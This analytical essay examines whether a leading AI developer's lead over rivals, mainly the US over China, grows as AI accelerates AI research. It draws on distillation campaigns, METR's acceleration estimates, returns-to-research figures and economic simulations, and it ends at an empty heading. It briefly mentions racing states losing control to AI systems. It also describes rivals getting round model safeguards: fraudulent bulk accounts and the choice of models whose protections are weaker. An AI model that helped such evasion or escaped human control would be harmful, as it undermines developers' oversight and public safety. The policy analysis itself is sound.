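If c is 90% and the pace of progress rises tenfold, the lead in ideas grows by 26%, but the lead in time shrinks from three years to four and a half months. If c is zero, the same rise in pace increases the lead in ideas tenfold and leaves the lead in time at three years.

Kokotajlo concluded that if most progress is shared, keeping a three-year lead throughout such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He withdrew the original argument, but still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it.

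### When a short lead could still be enough

The correction doesn't settle the matter, because faster progress also shortens the lead that a project needs. If the required lead shrinks from 30 years by the same factor that progress speeds up, it always amounts to as many ideas as the industrial world produced in 30 years. The leader's advantage is decisive once it has that many secret ideas. The table shows how many times faster than in the industrial era progress would have to be for the leader to reach that number, assuming that its lead is six months or three years at the old pace.

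| Share of progress that is public | Starting lead of six months | Starting lead of three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 times | 10 times |
| Half | 3,600 times | 100 times |
| 90% | practically impossible | practically impossible |

If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, as Christiano suggests, a three-year lead would become decisive as long as no more than half of progress was public. A six-month lead would become decisive only with almost complete secrecy, because even at 100 times the old pace, the leader could get only about a tenth of its progress from public discoveries. If AI research already runs several times faster than industrial progress did, a six-month lead today is worth more than the table shows, but it still wouldn't grow much if progress were widely shared.

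These results depend heavily on the follower making private discoveries at the same rate for its size as the leader. If the follower did little research of its own, the leader's stock of secret discoveries would grow much faster. Kokotajlo had a case like this in mind when he guessed that a company doing 30% of all strategically important research at the start of the takeoff could probably come to dominate. His guess is plausible if many small rivals do the other 70%, but not if a single rival does nearly as much as the leader.

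The lead also depends on how quickly the follower can copy. In the formula, public ideas reach everyone at once. If every discovery instead took six months to reach the follower, however fast research moved, a follower that relied on copying would always be at least six months behind. At 60 times the industrial pace, that lag would again be worth 30 years of industrial-era progress. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that spying and leaks might speed up less than technology because they are social processes. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make domination more likely than in earlier accelerations, but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

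At least one kind of copying is already fast. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, describes how the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Training a model on the answers takes longer, but AI could speed that up too.

### Leads that enlarge themselves

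Kokotajlo's correction is about progress in general, and any single project gets most of that progress from outside. AI systems that do AI research could change that, because a leader with better systems would make more of its discoveries in-house. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so even a small lead at that point becomes insurmountable.

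If the doubling time keeps getting shorter, the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's grows, but the lag in months does not necessarily grow. A follower that automates its research six months later, with equally good systems and as many chips, stays six months behind. It falls further behind in months only if it takes longer at each stage than the leader did. If it needs 12 months for what took the leader ten, a six-month lag becomes ten months after two years.

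Anthropic made an early forecast of this kind. In an investor presentation quoted by Amadori and colleagues, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. Those cycles have hardly begun, but Chinese developers have kept competing. Kimi K3 was closer to the American trend in July 2026 than the best Chinese model had been in April.

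Supporters of the doctrine also differ about how large a lead is necessary. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years, or even a few months in a rapid takeoff, could be decisive, because the leader could have substantially superhuman systems while its rival's were still roughly human-level. He also wants a long lead for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems, while one two months ahead would have no time to spare.

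In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that a tenfold speed-up would compress ten years of AI development into one, and think that a fast enough process could give one state a "strategic monopoly". They don't specify how many months of lead this would take, but with a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lead would contain five years of progress at the old pace. They also warn that states racing for a monopoly might lose control of the process and hand victory to the AI systems.

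Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months. If capability doubles every four months, the leader would have 8 to 64 times the follower's capability, compared with 2.83 times for a six-month lead. Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to let democracies set the rules for AI and bargain with China from a strong position. But it rejects the idea of a point after which one side has won for good, so its claim is more modest than Aschenbrenner's.

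The paper also explains why the follower would be slower. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI systems that do research also need chips, so a lead in compute becomes a lead in algorithms. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened export controls. Another analysis put the total processing power of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

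This is a better argument than the general claim that a lead helps the leader pull further ahead, because the follower is short of chips and cannot download them. But 11 times the compute does not necessarily produce 11 times the progress, and Chinese labs have so far stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and copying. The company would profit from most of the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss the mechanism.

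### Building on the leader's latest model

The economist Parker Whitfill raised an objection that applies even if AI does all the research. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 designs GPT-7, and GPT-7 designs GPT-8. If OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8, a rival can use it to design GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Customers get more help as the leader's model gets better at research.

The follower would not automatically overtake OpenAI, which could use GPT-8 for the same purpose and would have had it first. But the two would now have equally good AI researchers. OpenAI's remaining advantages would be its chips, its unpublished methods and the time between finishing GPT-8 and selling it.

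Chinese labs already use American models in this way. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how Alibaba used Claude to study new model designs and to build practice environments in which its own models learn by trial and error. Z.ai had Claude write training tasks, grade answers and filter data. This is part of the work that automated researchers would do, although people at the two companies still directed it.

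A leader can respond by keeping its best model to itself. It could instead sell an older or weaker general model, narrow tools, or finished products that its best AI had designed. It could also limit how much any customer uses, since running thousands of AI researchers takes a great deal of computing. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models to selected customers, and by September it had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. All the copying campaigns it found targeted models on general sale.

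Withholding a model costs money, however, and Christiano's objection about trade applies again. The cost depends on what customers will pay for the second-best model. The leader loses little money if customers are happy with a model six months old, but it will lose customers while withholding its newest model if rivals sell something nearly as good. A company under pressure from domestic competitors may therefore release a model that its government would rather keep from China.

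Secrecy also fails if somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough chips run the model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily steal them unless the labs improved their security. With a stolen automated researcher, China could start its own takeoff, and it might finish first by taking fewer precautions. A single theft could therefore erase a lead built up over years, so his case for a decisive American lead depends on much better security.

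### How much China learns from American models

Whether a lead shrinks or grows depends largely on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, researchers and data from those that come from the United States, through smuggled chips, training on American models' answers, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models as research assistants. They argue that the important question for anyone considering slowing American AI is how large the gap would then be, which depends on the balance between these two sources.

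American developers also learn from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. In Kokotajlo's comparison, this is part of the wind that blows on both cars.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the channel with the most published evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a normal way for companies to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A rival can also use it to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Answers that include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the student model can learn how to reach a result as well as the result itself.

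In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report gave much higher numbers for shorter periods:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
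| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's collection peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. Moonshot got some of its data by secretly forwarding its customers' questions to Claude. The customers thought they were using Kimi, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. All these counts are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how much the resulting models improved.

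In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and report that it greatly shortens their development times. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic likewise believes that Claude's reasoning went into Alibaba's Qwen 3.7. If these claims are right, the two best Chinese models of mid-2026 had learned directly from American ones.

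The agencies' account has at least one error in its dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of this. SCSP, which is also worried about distillation, acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't distinguish these from gains made by copying. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the progress came from copying, so we can't say whether the 90% in Kokotajlo's example is about right for Chinese labs.

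Distillation can start only when the follower gets access to the leader's model, and copying answers alone is unlikely to produce a model much better than the one it copies. It also takes computing power, so restrictions on chips reduce what a lab can do with the answers. A follower that relied entirely on distillation would stay behind for as long as the leader kept advancing. But faster progress by the leader would also give the follower better answers to copy, which is how a shared source of progress keeps a lead in months from growing.

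American companies have begun to make their models harder to copy. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic has made it harder for customers to extract the full text. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable 5 and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. One company's defences therefore help less if its competitors don't have them too.

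Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that such defences will stop distillation. Chinese students, programmers and professors also want American models, and a grey market supplies them at 70 to 90% below the official price. Sellers register accounts in bulk, forge identity documents, and sometimes recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. They can also sell their customers' conversations to AI labs. Uren thinks the American government's temporary export controls on Fable and Mythos probably prevented copying, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models.

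Pressure on Chinese labs has nevertheless increased. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that they could fall up to nine months behind as chip controls and the campaign against distillation take effect. If capability doubles every four months, a lag that grew from six months to nine would take the leader from 2.8 times the follower's capability to 4.8 times. But if the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell how much Chinese labs had been learning from American models, because they will have lost access to chips at the same time.

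## How far AI is speeding up AI research, and for whom

AI that speeds up AI research can multiply the amount of progress a six-month lead represents without making the lead longer in months. Suppose the leader's models become good enough to make all further progress m times as fast, and the follower's models become equally good L months later. In those L months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in m × L months at the old pace. After that both move at the new pace, so the lead stays at m × L months of progress at the old pace, and the follower still reaches each level L months after the leader.

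With a research speed-up of 4 and a lag of six months, the lead grows from six months of ordinary progress to 24. If task horizons ordinarily double every four months, that is six doublings instead of one and a half. Starting the leader at 16 hours again gives this:

| Months after the leader's speed-up | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 5.7 hours | 2.83 | 6 months |
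| 3 | 128 hours | 9.5 hours | 13.5 | 6 months |
| 6 | 1,024 hours | 16 hours | 64 | 6 months |
| 12 | 65,536 hours | 1,024 hours | 64 | 6 months |

A single increase in the pace of research, however large, raises the ratio only for L months, until the follower gets it too. The ratio keeps growing only if m keeps rising, which depends on whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner.

### Whether progress can feed on itself

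In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider the point at which AI systems can do all AI research without people. A company could then run far more automated researchers than the world has leading human ones, so progress would immediately become much faster. It might not keep accelerating, though. Better software (everything about an AI system except its chips, including training methods and data) lets the same chips run more and better automated researchers, but each improvement takes more work than the last because researchers make the easiest ones first.

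The balance depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done on it doubles. If software quality S is proportional to total research raised to the power r, and AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then

growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

When r is 1, the exponent is zero and S doubles at a steady rate. When r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles the AI systems that do the next round, so growth accelerates. When r is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which adds up quickly over ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement:

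| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | thousands of years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 8 months |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates, which range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. It also cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a possible range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration.

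Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown. But over the same years, AI companies also got much more computing power for experiments. If some of the improvement came from the extra computing power, r would be lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips, whose automated researchers might have more ideas than they could test. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply works if small experiments show what will work in the largest models.

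Forethought estimated that a new frontier model takes about three months to train, though fine-tuning an existing one is much faster. At three months per model, a six-month lead covers two generations of models. If better algorithms cut training to one month, the same lead would cover six.

Any acceleration would eventually end. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reached physical limits. A leader that reached those limits could not improve its software further, and a follower six months behind would reach them six months later. So even a self-sustaining acceleration gives only a temporary advantage, which matters most if the leader uses it before the follower catches up.

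### Trials of AI-assisted developers

Full automation is still some way off, so the evidence is about people who work with AI. The most careful experiments are METR's randomised trials. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

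METR (2026) then ran a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these results are too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

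Such experiments are getting harder to run because, as the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them. The second trial also predates Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much 2026 models help.

### What staff report

Surveys are easier to run, but people are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without AI. In the first METR trial, participants overestimated how much AI sped them up by about 40 percentage points.

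METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to reduce this problem by asking about value as well as speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. People use some of the freed-up time for things they wouldn't have bothered with if AI hadn't made them easy, such as an interactive chart of their data. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trials. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample wasn't representative.

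Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the real figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

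### From lines of code to research

Company records don't rely on memory, but they often measure the wrong thing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this implies for research.

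Kwa assumes that writing code took up half of researchers' time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output then grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means √8, or 2.8, times as much research. The result hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the multiple falls from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7.

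A researcher with 2.8 times the output still doesn't make research as a whole go 2.8 times as fast, because experiments need chips. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up ≈ (increase in researchers' output)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, the speed-up is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. So eight times the code could mean less than twice the research.

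Even that may be too much, because AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate of researchers' output falls to about 2. But AI probably helps with reading, planning and analysis too, which would raise the estimate. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

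AI models have improved more slowly at judging what to research than at carrying it out. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comparison favors the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In September, Anthropic said that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, according to *Anthropic says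 Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

### The November estimates

A lead between countries depends on how fast models improve, which in turn depends on everything a laboratory does. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring this speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

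The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

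Anthropic's own estimates were also rising. In April, it put the AI-driven speed-up at well below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August still put the factor below two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research in July.

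The AI Futures Project converted METR's findings into a 1.7x speed-up caused by AI alone, which is about 2^0.8 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The result shocked the group, because even the most aggressive version of its model, from less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

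The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the forecast date for full automation of coding back by about three to five years, largely because the group had come to expect smaller speed-ups along the way. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts had barely changed. The group then gave Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speed-up in coding as a factor of 2, between the results of METR's trials and Anthropic's staff poll. The November forecasts draw on several methods, but METR's report influenced them most, so they also depend on evidence that few people have seen.

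Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to account for the doubled pace of AI progress. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If software accounts for half of ordinary progress and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She assumes that researchers and experiment compute matter equally, so researchers' output has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster, she thinks the required increase today might be about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

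| Period | Source | What AI speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | METR's first trial | Developers' tasks | 0.84 |
| Late 2025 | METR's second trial | Developers' tasks | 1.04–1.2 |
| Early 2026 | METR's survey | Value of technical work | 1.4–2 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's poll | Researchers' output | 4 |
| Spring 2026 | Kwa | Researchers' output | 2.5 |
| Autumn 2026 | Cotra | Researchers' output | about 10 |
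| Autumn 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Progress in capability | 1.7 |

Some of these figures differ because the models improved between 2025 and late 2026. Others differ because they measure different things. For example, researchers' output could increase tenfold while capability progress less than doubles in speed. Kwa's and Cotra's estimates are harder to reconcile. The formula Kwa uses implies that doubling the pace of research takes 3.5 times the output per researcher, while Cotra thinks doubling the pace of capability progress takes about ten times. They differ partly because Cotra separates the compute used to train the final model from the compute used in experiments, and allows for ideas getting harder to find.

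Only the last row belongs in the m × L calculation. With m = 1.7, a six-month lead is worth about ten months of ordinary progress. Using the 12 that Anthropic's staff report would make the same lead appear to be worth six years.

### Who gets the speed-up

The calculation also assumes that the follower has to wait L months for the speed-up. It may get it sooner, by using the leader's models, or later, if it lacks the chips to run enough automated researchers. Let D be the number of months it waits. While the follower waits, the leader gains m − 1 extra months of ordinary progress every month, so

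lead in ordinary progress = L + (m − 1) × D

and the lag on the calendar eventually settles at that figure divided by m. The next table uses METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed, a starting lag of six months and an ordinary doubling time of four.

| Follower gets the speed-up after | Lead in ordinary progress | Ratio of task horizons | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | 2.8 | 3 months |
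| 1.5 months | 7.5 months | 3.7 | 3.75 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 8 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 23 | 9 months |

If AI assistance had already helped bring the doubling time down to four months, the ratios in the table are too high. But the order of the rows would be the same, and the delay between one side getting the speed-up and the other getting it matters as much as the speed-up itself. When both sides get it at once, as with Kokotajlo's wind, the ratio doesn't change and the lag halves.

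Public models shorten the delay. Alibaba, for instance, could use Claude for research without waiting for Qwen to become equally good. When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, every other Chinese laboratory can use that model for research too. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. If followers could always use the leader's best model six weeks after the leader's staff first did, D would be 1.5 months and the speed-up would hardly widen the ratio. That assumption is optimistic for the follower, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and doesn't officially sell to China.

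Theft could shorten the delay further. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI that replaces human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

Internal models have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, since the released ones alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. If the models that do the most to speed up research stay inside the company, a follower gets help only from older models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A Chinese laboratory has more compute than an ordinary user, but it too would have to divide it between running automated researchers, running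 their experiments and serving customers.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of chips would slow research. Anthropic's policy paper put America's potential advantage in compute at 11 to 1. The formula implies that a laboratory with an eleventh of the leader's compute and equally productive researchers would do research at about a third of the leader's pace. Chinese developers have so far kept up much better than that, presumably thanks to diffusion. The slowdown could be larger if automated researchers take over, since a laboratory with fewer chips would also have fewer researchers.

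On present evidence, the leader probably gains more from the speed-up than the follower, because it has the best models and the most chips to run them on. How much more depends on how long companies keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic's redactions suggest it believes that a description of how it works with AI would also be enough to speed up its rivals.

The balance may shift again if AI starts to improve chips. Forethought describes two slower feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and robots build more chip factories. Better designs take many months to reach data centres, and new factories take years to build.

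| What AI improves | Chance of lasting acceleration | Who would probably benefit most |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | about 50% | The United States, and owners of AI chips and algorithms |
| Software and chip design | about 75% | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | about 90% | Countries with strong industry, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

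A few months' lead in software therefore matters least in the kind of acceleration that is most likely to last. If a factory takes three years to build, a country that starts construction a year earlier, or builds faster, can make up for a six-month lag in models. But the acceleration in software would come first, and a large enough software lead could decide the outcome before the factories were finished. Forethought's percentages also leave out regulation and conflict.

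### How a growing ratio would show up

Researchers could tell these cases apart by tracking both the lag in months and the gap in points. At the American trend of 14 points a year, a six-month lag on the ECI is a gap of seven points. Suppose the American pace doubles to 28 points a year. If Chinese developers double their pace at the same time, the gap will stay at seven points and the lag will fall to three months. If they do so six months later, the lag will stay at six months and the gap will grow to 14 points. If they don't speed up, they will be 21 points and nine months behind after a year.

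A gap that grows from seven points to 14 and then stops indicates a one-off speed-up. If AI progress kept accelerating itself, the gap would grow again after the follower reached the leader's earlier pace, while the lag stayed at about six months. The leader's doubling time for task horizons would shorten repeatedly, and the follower's would shorten by the same amount half a year later. Both the gap and the leader's pace matter, because the gap would also widen if China lost access to chips, even though American models would be improving no faster than before.

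The public record up to July 2026 shows no such pattern. Between April and July, China's lag and the gap in points both shrank. But those figures leave out unreleased models, where Anthropic's acceleration is clearest. A proper comparison would date each model in both countries from the day its developer began using it for research, but no laboratory publishes those dates regularly.

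## Simulations of a leader and a follower

Nobody can yet observe what happens to a lead once AI does most AI research, so researchers have simulated a leader and a follower, with widely differing results. In a 2026 model from RAND, an American research organisation, half of the simulated leaders end up a hundred times richer than their followers. In Gan's model, the follower catches up within a year if the leader stops. Much of the difference comes from how fast the follower can copy the leader in each model.

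### When a head start feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies in which AI can do any job a person can. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term covers income and productivity and leaves open whether the leader could turn them into military power.

The model tracks three gaps between the economies: in technology (how good the AI is), in deployment (how much of the economy uses it) and in hardware. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. A widening gap therefore means that the ratio is growing, not just the absolute difference.

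With x for the technology gap and z for the deployment gap, and with plenty of hardware, the gaps change each year by

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z

The two λs determine how each gap changes by itself. If λₓ is negative, the technology gap shrinks as the follower copies and catches up; at −0.14, it halves in five years. If λₓ is positive, the gap widens because better AI helps to build better AI. Sytsma always makes λ_z negative, because the use of a technology tends to spread. The other two numbers connect the gaps. Wider use produces experience and data that improve the technology (β), and better technology has more uses (ρ).

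Suppose λₓ is negative too. A technology gap of x then supports a deployment gap of about ρx/|λ_z|, which adds βρx/|λ_z| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λₓ|x. The lead therefore grows if

βρ > λₓλ_z

In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly. The logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower grows at a continuous rate of about 0.7 a year, so it doubles, and the ratio squares, about once a year. A leader 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would be 21% ahead after one year and 46% ahead after two, and would be at 21 times the follower's level after five.

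Hardware limits usually slow the growth of the lead. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its chips and power stations can run, deployment can grow only as fast as hardware does, and hardware depends on how much of its extra income the leader invests. If investors move quickly, the condition for the lead to grow becomes βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ), where μ is the strength of that investment and λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself. In the same example, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead still grows, but its logarithm takes four and a half years to double instead of one. In another example, the lead would also grow if hardware were plentiful, but a shortage makes it shrink instead, and it takes about 30 years to halve.

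### What the simulations show

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The leader begins with a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, during which it pulls ahead for reasons outside the model. A head start differs from a lag of the same length. At the middle of Sytsma's range, a six-month head start puts the leader about 28% ahead, whereas a six-month lag in task horizon currently means that the leader's horizon is 2.83 times the follower's. Investors move capital to where AI makes it most productive, immediately in half of the runs ("fast capital") and gradually in the other half.

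| Head start | Lead fades, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

To become 100 times richer than the follower in 20 years, the leader has to outgrow it by about 26% a year. In the runs missing from the table, the lead is growing but hasn't reached 100-fold. Sytsma classes these as decisive advantages too, but after 20 years the average leader in this group is only about 30% richer than its follower, which a government would find hard to tell from an ordinary lead.

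A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes the share of leads that fade, which stays near 20%. This result is built into the equations, which are linear while hardware is plentiful and also while it is short. Under either condition, whether a gap grows depends on the λs and the links between the gaps, not on its size, and a longer head start only makes the starting gap larger. The simulations therefore can't show whether a real lead has to pass some minimum size before it reinforces itself.

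The range for λₓ matters even more. Technological progress was self-reinforcing (λₓ > 0) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, or 96%. But Sytsma drew λₓ from between −0.30 and 0.50, and five eighths of that range is above zero. Whenever λₓ is positive, λₓλ_z is negative, while βρ never is, so the lead grows whatever the other values are. The value of λₓ alone therefore guaranteed that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would diverge. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% (82) of the other 1,500 or so.

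The finding that half of all leaders become overwhelmingly dominant thus depends mostly on how often the model includes self-reinforcing technology. The relevant share is 5% for a reader who doubts that AI progress will feed on itself and 78% for one who is sure it will.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma derived it from estimates that automated research would speed up software progress three to six times, and assumed that a quarter of the gain would remain after copying. A leader whose research stays faster by a fixed factor gains the same percentage on its rival every year. With λₓ at 0.50, that percentage keeps growing, and the ratio between leader and rival squares every 17 months. A one-off speed-up, however large, supports only the constant percentage gain.

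The 82 exceptions show how dominance could arise without self-improving AI. In 80 of them, the leader invested its extra income in hardware, used the hardware to deploy more AI, and learned from the deployment. Only two relied on deployment and learning alone, because a hardware shortage usually limits a growing deployment lead. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of 14.5 years to reach a 100-fold gap by these routes and about ten years with self-reinforcing technology. The fastest runs took three years.

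### Stopping a lead that is already growing

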